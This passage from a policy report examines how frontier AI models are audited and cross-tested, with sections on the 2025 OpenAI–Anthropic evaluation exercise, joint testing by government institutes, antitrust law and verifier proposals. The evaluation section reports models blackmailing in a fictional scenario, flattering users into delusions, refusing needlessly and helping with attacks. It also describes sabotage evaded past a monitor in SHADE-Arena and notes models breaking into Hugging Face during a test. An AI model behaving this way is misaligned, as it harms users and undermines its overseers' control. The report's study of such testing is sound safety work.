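The main weakness of internal audits is independence. The Gujarat experiment showed how badly auditors can perform when the company they audit chooses and pays them, and internal auditors are even closer to the company. The comparison is a little unfair because plants in Gujarat bought audits to satisfy a regulator, while an internal audit is for a board that may want to know about problems. But an AI company's board faces much the same commercial pressure as its managers. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Schuett, who expected independence to be hard to protect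 in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an internal auditor could have warned the board that the safeguards might not meet the framework's wording. The board could still have approved the release, and the public might never have heard about the warning. Internal audits are therefore much better at helping a careful company find its mistakes than at persuading outsiders that it is careful.

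Developers that choose this route can use existing auditing rules instead of inventing their own. Gomez and colleagues draw on the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, which apply across many industries. A developer could adopt those standards and still keep every test, document and model inside the company.

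## Trials in which developers tested each other's models

A competitor has more reason to look for faults in a developer's models than an auditor who works for that developer. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other's safety researchers test their models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) calls this the first major exercise of its kind. Both companies have since replaced the models several times, so the results now matter mainly as evidence about this method of testing.

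### How the 2025 exercise worked

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it considered a fair sample of OpenAI's most widely used models. All six models were already on the market. Each company used the other's public API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of its models' external filters, because they would have blocked many of the test requests. This did not change the models' own training to refuse harmful requests.

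The companies mostly looked for bad tendencies, and neither tried to measure how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen. OpenAI ran sets of questions and staged scenarios it already used on its own models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side, which relied heavily on an automated auditor. A version of Claude that complies with almost any request played the user and improvised long conversations from 250 starting instructions. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, almost always with no indication of which model was being tested. Each averaged score covers about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

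The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

### What each company found

| Test | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret from the user | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more errors |
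| Jailbreaks: 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways | OpenAI | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Lying and sabotage in 13 staged tasks, with 100 runs of each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |
| Cooperation with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Sonnet 4 were much more cautious |
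| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Flattery | Anthropic | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | 9% of runs for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, in a modified version of the test |

In the factual tests, the Claude models declined to answer more often than o3. When OpenAI asked for details about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more. On short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so Claude's caution mostly affected how often it answered. Out of 100 questions about music, Sonnet 4 would refuse 81 and get about five right, while Opus 4 would refuse 62 and get about 19 right.

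Anthropic's most worrying results concerned misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with buying nuclear materials on the dark web, making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events. A simple request was usually enough if the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's first message) encouraged the model to cooperate. Anthropic tested the models without their full set of external filters, so OpenAI's products may have blocked many of these requests in practice.

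The models sometimes flattered simulated users to the point of encouraging delusions. They usually advised the user to seek help at first, but began supporting the delusions after the user ignored this advice for a few turns. This was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4. Even o3, which did best overall, once sided with a simulated cancer patient who believed an oncologist was poisoning them.

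Rankings could also change with the method. In Anthropic's main audit, o3 resisted misuse better than Opus 4 did. Anthropic then ran a second automated auditor 50 times on each model, without giving it any starting scenarios, and o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. A shared testing body should therefore be wary of relying on a single test.

### Whether the outsiders found anything new

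Neither company named a serious flaw in its own models that only the other's tests had found. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, and that o3's good results agreed with OpenAI's own findings. It credited Anthropic with testing some unusual areas, such as whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality. Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had learned about limitations in its models from OpenAI's results, but didn't specify which ones. OpenAI had recommended that Anthropic pay particular attention to Claude's refusals.

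This is fairly weak evidence that the companies already knew everything the tests found, since a developer has little reason to announce that a competitor surprised it. The exercise was useful even if the developers learned nothing new. OpenAI may have known that GPT-4.1 would help plan an attack, but its customers probably didn't until Anthropic published the result.

By then OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, and each company reported that its new model did better on some of the problems. The tests can't have contributed much to GPT-5's improvements, because most of its training had probably taken place by the time they ended, about a month before its release.

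### Testing an unfamiliar model

OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes marked Claude's acceptable refusals as failures. In one test, a landlord asked how to keep out families and disabled people without appearing to break the law. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Opus 4 instead listed lawful ways to treat all applicants equally, and the grader recorded this as a failure. After reading many such cases, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

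The errors had made a competitor look worse, and to its credit, OpenAI corrected that impression. But a testing arrangement shouldn't depend on a rival being this scrupulous. It would be safer to let the company that made the model see the full conversations and challenge the grades.

Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which caused problems when it tested OpenAI's models. The models had to write their requests to use tools as ordinary text, although OpenAI's API has a dedicated mechanism for this. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the software.

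Anthropic did use the dedicated mechanism for a test called SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. But its software discarded the models' hidden reasoning after each turn, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini the most. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, which would make them look more dangerous. But Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to this imperfect set-up, which suggests that an outside tester can easily underestimate a model it doesn't know how to run.

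Testing every model the same way can make the test less realistic for some of them. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude didn't have. OpenAI left these messages out when it tested whether users could trick a model acting as a maths tutor into giving away the answer. When it put them back, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Leaving the messages out makes the comparison between companies fairer, but including them is closer to how a business would use OpenAI's models, so a shared body would probably need to run both versions.

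The companies also had uneven access to each other's models. OpenAI could read some of Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and had to drop every test that relied on it. OpenAI had developed most of its lying and sabotage scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems, so these tests may miss weaknesses that only the other company's models have. Both companies therefore warned readers against precise comparisons.

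### The 2026 talks on a binding agreement

The two companies later discussed testing each other's models under a legally binding contract. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks on 21 September 2026, citing one person with knowledge of them. *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a summary by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the main terms. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. The companies and their lawyers had held the talks earlier that year. It was unclear whether they had reached a final agreement, and neither company commented.

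Other outlets disagreed about whether the talks were still going on. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* described them as continuing. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* quoted a podcast's summary that the deal had been "abandoned for unknown reasons".

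The talks had probably lapsed. The Information's headline is in the past tense, and its article dates the idea to "the recent past", before that year's cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. The claim that the companies abandoned the deal is still second-hand. By early December 2026 neither company had announced an agreement.

Ehsan suggests three obstacles: trade secrets, copying and legal liability. The first two are less convincing for released models, because any customer can already query those models through the API. Anthropic had published results from blackmail tests of OpenAI's models in separate research. Relaxed filters would give a tester somewhat more access than a customer has, but accounts of the 2026 terms don't mention relaxed filters.

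Liability is a better explanation. If a rival's experts warn a developer in writing that its model is dangerous, a court may later treat the warning as proof that the developer knew of the danger. Ehsan points out that only companies that agree to testing create this record, so requiring testing of every company would remove the disadvantage. This is his own reasoning in an article for investors, and he has no evidence that liability ended the talks.

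The promise not to keep data could also have made the tests less reliable. OpenAI found its grader's mistakes by reviewing Claude's answers. If the promise covered transcripts, a tester would have to finish this review before deleting them, and nobody could re-examine a disputed result later.

### One protocol for several government institutes

OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests, so the exercise couldn't show whether two teams would get the same result from the same test. A network of government AI institutes has come closer to checking this. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. They ran joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources'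 *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third and most ambitious exercise tested AI agents, and every member except the United States took part. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

Singapore's part had 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight other languages and gave them to two models, which made 2,844 runs if both models attempted every task in every language. Two other models and people fluent in each language graded the results. The institutes then measured how often the human and machine grades disagreed, since OpenAI had run into such disagreements with Claude. But the human graders could consult the machine grades, which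 may have made the two agree more often.

The protocol also had to define failure, and it counted refusing a harmful request as a pass but refusing a harmless one as a failure. OpenAI's factual tests, by contrast, scored a refusal above a wrong answer. A very cautious model could therefore do well in one company's tests and badly in a joint exercise, even if it behaved the same way in both. Any shared standard would have to settle questions such as how to score refusals before developers could compare their results.

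Singapore's part was a weak test of whether different teams get the same result, because Singapore ran the main tests for everyone. The other institutes helped with translation, grading and analysis, and France and South Korea also tried variations of their own. The cyber part tested repeatability better because three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The institutes also examined how prompt wording and bugs in the test computers affected the cyber results. They cared more about finding such problems than about scoring the models.

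Test settings can greatly affect results, as AISI's separate cyber tests with larger token budgets showed. Two careful teams could run the same tasks on the same model and reach very different conclusions unless the protocol fixed the token budget, prompts, tools and grading method.

The third exercise suggested that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. The Singapore and South Korea institutes have since tested for this together, on a smaller scale, using 12 routine tasks such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) combines scenarios, agent software and scoring rules from both institutes. Two developers could start the same way by pooling their tests for one risk.

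Joint testing doesn't necessarily make every participant a capable tester. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each institute's documented role in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. In the third, Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, translated and graded results in Kiswahili, and contributed to the cyber analysis, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. A small developer could similarly contribute good test questions to a shared body and still depend on larger members to run the tests.

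### Cost, secrecy and consequences

Neither company published the cost of the 2025 exercise. OpenAI found Anthropic's models fairly straightforward to test and thought that common software and standards would make such testing easier. Bowman and colleagues, however, wrote that coordinating directly with another developer takes "substantial logistical investment", and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought that publishing test materials could work better at scale, and Anthropic had already released some of its own. Publishing tests avoids most of the negotiation, although models may learn them.

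On 14 September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese developers all test each other's models before release. He acknowledged that his rivals had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. The workload would rise quickly with more companies. If eight companies each tested one model from every other company, they would carry out 56 evaluations. They would also need 28 contracts if each pair negotiated its own, but only eight if they used a shared body.

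Musk's plan would make it much harder for developers to protect their secrets than the 2025 exercise did. Rivals would get early API access and could warn the public about problems that a developer hadn't fixed, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic fear even neutral evaluators could carry secrets to competitors after working on their premises. The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

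Testing through an API also misses much of the risk that is specific to one company. Anthropic learned about the OpenAI models it tested, but not about ChatGPT's full protections, OpenAI's internal security or the models that only OpenAI's staff could use. Even a thorough examination of OpenAI's released models could have missed the models that broke into Hugging Face.

No release depended on the 2025 results, and neither company could require the other to fix anything, which probably made it easier to be candid. If a bad result could delay a competitor's product, the tester would have a commercial reason to exaggerate the problems it found. Two companies that regularly test each other might instead be lenient, since each would soon be tested by the other. Competition authorities might object to either exaggeration or leniency. OpenAI and Anthropic also volunteered, so their good behaviour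 is a poor guide to how a developer with more to hide would act.

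## What competition law permits and what audit laws require

Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so any joint testing or standard-setting has to comply with competition law. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide a market or produce less, are illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons, because they nearly always hurt customers.

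The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Act. State attorneys general, businesses and customers can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. A developer could therefore be sued even if it is on good terms with the government.

### What competitors can agree on

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven ways for developers to cooperate on safety. Felstead thinks joint testing, incident sharing and joint model-building are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, but sees considerable risk in an agreement to pause. The other ratings in the table apply the same principles.

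| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Low | Testers learn about a competitor's unreleased products |
| Sharing reports of incidents | Low | The reports reveal customers or business plans |
| Building models for use in safety tests | Low | The joint work spreads into commercial products |
| Sharing safety methods | Low to moderate | The companies also discuss prices or release dates |
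| Pooling computing power for safety work | Low to moderate | One company gains control over something a competitor needs |
| Setting standards | Low to moderate | The standard shuts out a competitor |
| Pausing development | High | Customers get fewer or later products |

Agreeing on a test method restricts developers very little. If five developers all use the same 300 biology questions, each can still decide what to release, when, and at what price. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 also gives joint testing some legal protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing, and companies that notify the government of such a venture can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of three times that amount.

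Standards are riskier because they can exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing the plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that antitrust law applied to their conduct. Large AI developers could face a similar case if they packed a committee to pass a test that only they could afford.

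A 2004 amendment extended the 1993 Act's protection to standards organisations, but only those that are open, balance different interests, decide by consensus and allow appeals. The amendment doesn't protect the companies that take part. The Frontier Model Forum would probably struggle to qualify because its board consists of its members' own representatives. The Appia Foundation has a broader membership and might come closer to qualifying.

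The competition-law risk of sharing information depends on what a competitor could do with it. A warning that a certain phrase makes models ignore their safeguards doesn't reveal anything about prices, but a test result for an unreleased model may help competitors guess its release date. A shared testing body could reduce this risk by giving each company only the results for its own models.

### Why release dates are the riskiest subject

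Companies that agree to release models later are agreeing to supply less, at least for a time. If a court applied the per se rule, it would not consider whether the delay made anyone safer. Courts sometimes relax that rule for unfamiliar arrangements, or where a product couldn't exist without cooperation. Sports leagues are the usual example, because teams have to agree on the rules before they can play. AI developers can sell models without agreeing on when to release them, so this exception may not help them much.

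Even under the rule of reason, the argument that competition is dangerous has little chance of succeeding. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers would do better to argue that joint testing produces better or more trustworthy models than to argue that they had to stop competing.

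Felstead examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers pause when any model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and resume once they have investigated the problem and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about.

| Version | Who decides to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little |
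| Pausing agreement | The companies, under a contract with each other | Considerable, and a court might apply the per se rule |
| Common auditor | An auditor that has a separate contract with each company | Considerable, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | The government | None |

A shared body that could hold up releases would look much like the common auditor. Even if each developer signed a separate contract with it, courts could still find that competitors who coordinated through a third party had an agreement with each other. If Google's model failed and the body told OpenAI to pause as well, OpenAI's customers would lose out because of a problem at Google. A rule that used objective criteria and held back only the model that failed them would be easier to defend.

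FINRA, the body that oversees stockbrokers, can punish its members partly because Congress gave the SEC authority over it. Courts have held that securities law can displace antitrust law where the SEC actively supervises. An AI body with similar powers would probably need its own legislation.

A promise to help a competitor can also raise competition law problems. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and assist it. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but assisting the other company would presumably require that company's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal might count as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

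### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. He wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

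On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Their concern is reasonable because large companies can use strict rules to raise their rivals' costs.

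The Justice Department was more welcoming but did not offer a waiver either. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, the department was considering whether to update its 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI. Under that guidance, companies can generally share technical information about attacks. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

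The two developers were partly talking about different things. Sharing jailbreaks or testing each other's models probably needs no waiver, so OpenAI was right about that work. Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate their pace, which carries far more legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes much the same distinction. It reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law already allows legitimate safety cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

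But the companies had reason to fear lawsuits. On 18 September, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the case relies largely on Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies on the same day.

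The subscribers have to prove an agreement. Companies don't break the law just by behaving alike, and endorsing an essay is much weaker than promising to delay a particular model. Still, a proposal followed by same-day replies looks more like an agreement than four companies slowing down independently. In Lawfare, Felstead quotes a leading developer as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. If several developers published such statements, a plaintiff could present them as offers and acceptances.

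Government guidance would help less against private suits, because it only describes how the agencies intend to act. Courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. The remedies Felstead compares differ mainly in how much protection they give.

| Remedy | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan | It can decline to answer or change its mind later |
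| New guidelines | The agencies explain how they would judge safety cooperation | They don't bind private plaintiffs |
| Exemption for sharing information about frontier risks | Removes antitrust liability for exchanges meant to prevent harm | Congress has to pass it |
| Amendment to the 1993 Act | Allows temporary, reviewable pauses linked to specific dangers | Congress has to pass it, and companies could misuse it |

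New guidelines would fill a gap left in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had been in place since 2000. The old guidelines included "safety zones" for some agreements, such as those between companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. The leading AI developers would probably have exceeded that limit. Burns Media (2026) reports that the agencies extended a public consultation on guidance that they had announced in February 2026.

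The exemption would follow an approach Congress used for cybersecurity in 2015. Felstead supports a draft from the Law Reform Institute that would cover information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier model's risks, which could be broad enough to include joint testing. But some companies might describe a commercial agreement as risk reduction, so the draft would still let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

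Antitrust law probably explains only part of the developers' caution. In April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said his team was monitoring cooperation in AI, but he declined to comment on the companies' joint work against Chinese model copying, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). That could reasonably have worried a cautious lawyer. Yet any developer could have asked for a business review letter, and Felstead had found no legal barrier to doing so. If developers badly wanted a joint testing body, asking for one of these letters would have been an easy first step.

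### What audit laws require

While competition law limits joint arrangements, some new laws push developers towards outside checks. Most leave testing and auditing company by company.

| Text | Who it covers | Outside testing or audit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | None required | In force since January 2026 |
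| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | None required | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Signed in July 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Companies that choose to take part | Certification by one of up to five approved verifiers | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Companies that choose to take part | Certification in return for protection from lawsuits | Failed in 2026 |
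| Federal FRONTIER Act | The largest frontier developers | Audits by licensed verifiers | Not yet law |
| European Union's code of practice | Developers that sign it | Independent testing, with exceptions | In effect |

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a safety framework. Illinois will also require an independent auditor to check each company's compliance. Confirming that a company followed its own rules does not show that the rules were good.

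California might still add more outside oversight. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend within two months how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). One aim of the order is to speed up independent oversight of AI companies.

The revenue thresholds keep the cost manageable. For a company with $520 million in revenue, a moderate audit priced at $1 million would cost about 0.2% of revenue. The thresholds also let a small company with a very capable model escape most of the duties. California's law first applies a computing test, which counts a model as frontier if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that thresholds based on the model gradually bring in smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, which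 adding a revenue test avoids.

The European Union's AI safety rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, however small the company. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code promise to test these models in-house and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the EU's AI Office for support and may comply in simpler ways.

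The code therefore leaves each company to find its own evaluator. But the AI Act, the law behind the code, also requires developers to use standardised test protocols that reflect the state of the art. Felstead notes that the Act raises safety practices in a coordinated way. These rules favour joint standards combined with company-by-company testing. Developers also run less antitrust risk when they follow a legal requirement than when they agree on a standard among themselves.

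### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would replace the single shared body with a market of licensed private ones, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains the basic model, in which the government decides what safety outcomes it wants, licensed IVOs compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and companies volunteer for the checks. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

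In Ball's design, a government body licenses private organisations with the necessary expertise and independence from the industry. These organisations write the detailed requirements and certify developers that meet them. The government audits each organisation every year and can revoke its licence. In return for joining, a developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that its users cause by misusing its models.

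Ball wants several verifiers because nobody yet knows which safety rules work best. Some might require many tests before release, while others might monitor more closely how customers use a model. Developers could choose an approach that suits their products, which would help address risks specific to each company. A verifier could also pass safety information between clients. Ball goes too far when he says antitrust law makes such an intermediary necessary, since developers can probably share many kinds of technical warning directly.

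Ball's legal protection gives developers a reason to join, but it covers only misuse by customers. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the developer could be protected. The protection wouldn't apply to the incident in which OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face during a test, because no customer was misusing them. This limit is sensible, since a developer has more control over its own tests than over its customers. But a developer with less to fear from lawsuits may put less effort into preventing misuse, and the verifier has to make up for that.

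The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use licensed verifiers. *The Inspector* (thesythesis.ai) reports that the bill grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft, which would have required two audits a year from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by comparing AI developers with Boeing, which can't decide on its own that a plane is ready to fly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, verifiers could reach different verdicts on similar companies.

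Under the version of the bill introduced in July, verifiers would audit developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. This differs from how the bill's supporters describe independent verification. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compares it to a crash test of the product itself, but the audits would be closer to an inspection of a car company's safety department.

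### Who chooses the referee

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, also published by the Institute for Law & AI) objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot. The same conflict of interest undermined Gujarat's audits.

Competition among verifiers could make the problem worse because the market is small. If five developers hired five different verifiers, each verifier would depend entirely on one client. A single shared body would be harder for any one developer to threaten, though its mistakes would affect them all.

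The threat of losing a licence should make verifiers more careful, but the government might not detect leniency until something goes wrong. The government could also copy the Gujarat reforms by assigning verifiers, paying them from a common pool and repeating some of their tests. Developers would then lose the freedom to pick the verifier that best understood their models, which was one attraction of Ball's design.

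Like Trout, AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses a developer's risk has money at stake. To make AI easier to insure, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on losses, and a federal backstop for the largest losses. CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs, so it treats insurance and verification as complementary.

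The government could instead do the testing itself. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. The point about independence seems right, but the one about speed seems optimistic given how small the US testing centre is. Under one proposed framework that the institute reviewed, developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so a staff shortage could allow models to be released before the required tests were finished.

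## What the developers chose in 2026

Competition law left developers room to test together and write common rules, so their choices in 2026 are fairly direct evidence of what they prefer. An essay praising a shared body is weak evidence, because a chief executive gives up almost nothing by writing it. A signed public commitment is stronger evidence, because journalists and customers can check whether the company keeps it, and handing over an unreleased model is stronger still. The heads of the leading developers mostly spoke in favour of joint testing and standards, but the document they signed leaves nearly all the work to the individual companies.

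### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a detailed plan for a shared body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Developers would provide most of the money, and Hassabis expects the body to need a lot to attract expert staff and pay for the computing power used in large-scale tests. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), most board members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

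The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and the scores at which a model counts as "frontier-class". A developer with such a model would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with tests related to national security. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

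A developer would therefore delegate some of its testing, standard-setting and eventually part of the decision to release. At the $2 million a day assumed earlier, a 30-day delay would cost a large developer $60 million, nearly five times the $12.5 million it saved on testing in the same example. The plan makes commercial sense for such a company only if the review overlaps with its own final checks or brings some other benefit. The length of the review is also uncertain. Hassabis writes "up to 30 days", which would allow a one-week review, while Fortune (2026) describes the proposed review as lasting at least 30 days.

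Protection from sudden government orders could be one of those other benefits. In June the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, as Axios reports. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. Hassabis called the action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". Companies can plan around a review of known length much more easily than around a sudden order. The situation resembles Van Koten and Ortmann's model, in which an industry body polices its members more strictly because the government would otherwise step in.

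Hassabis would have the body update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace those that had become too easy for models. Developers would initially help write the tests, but the body would later create its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. Quarterly updates would be ambitious because tests can take longer than that to build. The UK's AI Security Institute took five months to build its Zero Energy network, so a body that wanted one new test of that size each quarter would need two teams building at once. If developers release a major model about every 110 days, each new model would usually face different tests from the one before, so the body would have to keep some old tests to see whether models were becoming more dangerous.

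Start-ups and academic groups would be exempt as long as their models stayed below the frontier scores. The exemption depends on the model's capabilities, unlike the revenue thresholds in California and New York, so a small company with one very capable model would have to comply. Foreign and openly released models could also fall under the rules. A capability threshold makes sense for safety, because a pathogen is no less dangerous if a small company's model helped to make it, but it is harder on small developers. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, and start-ups mostly don't.

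Hassabis thinks the "frontier" label would carry prestige, which might attract some companies. They could want the label for the wrong reason if customers took it to mean that a model was safe, when it would only mean that the model was capable enough to need testing.

He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Developers would run a considerable antitrust risk if they arranged this among themselves, which is one reason his plan needs the government.

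### What the other chief executives asked for

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had set out their own plans shortly before. Axios reports that all three men want outside testing before release and a body that can limit access to dangerous systems, but they disagree about who should be in charge.

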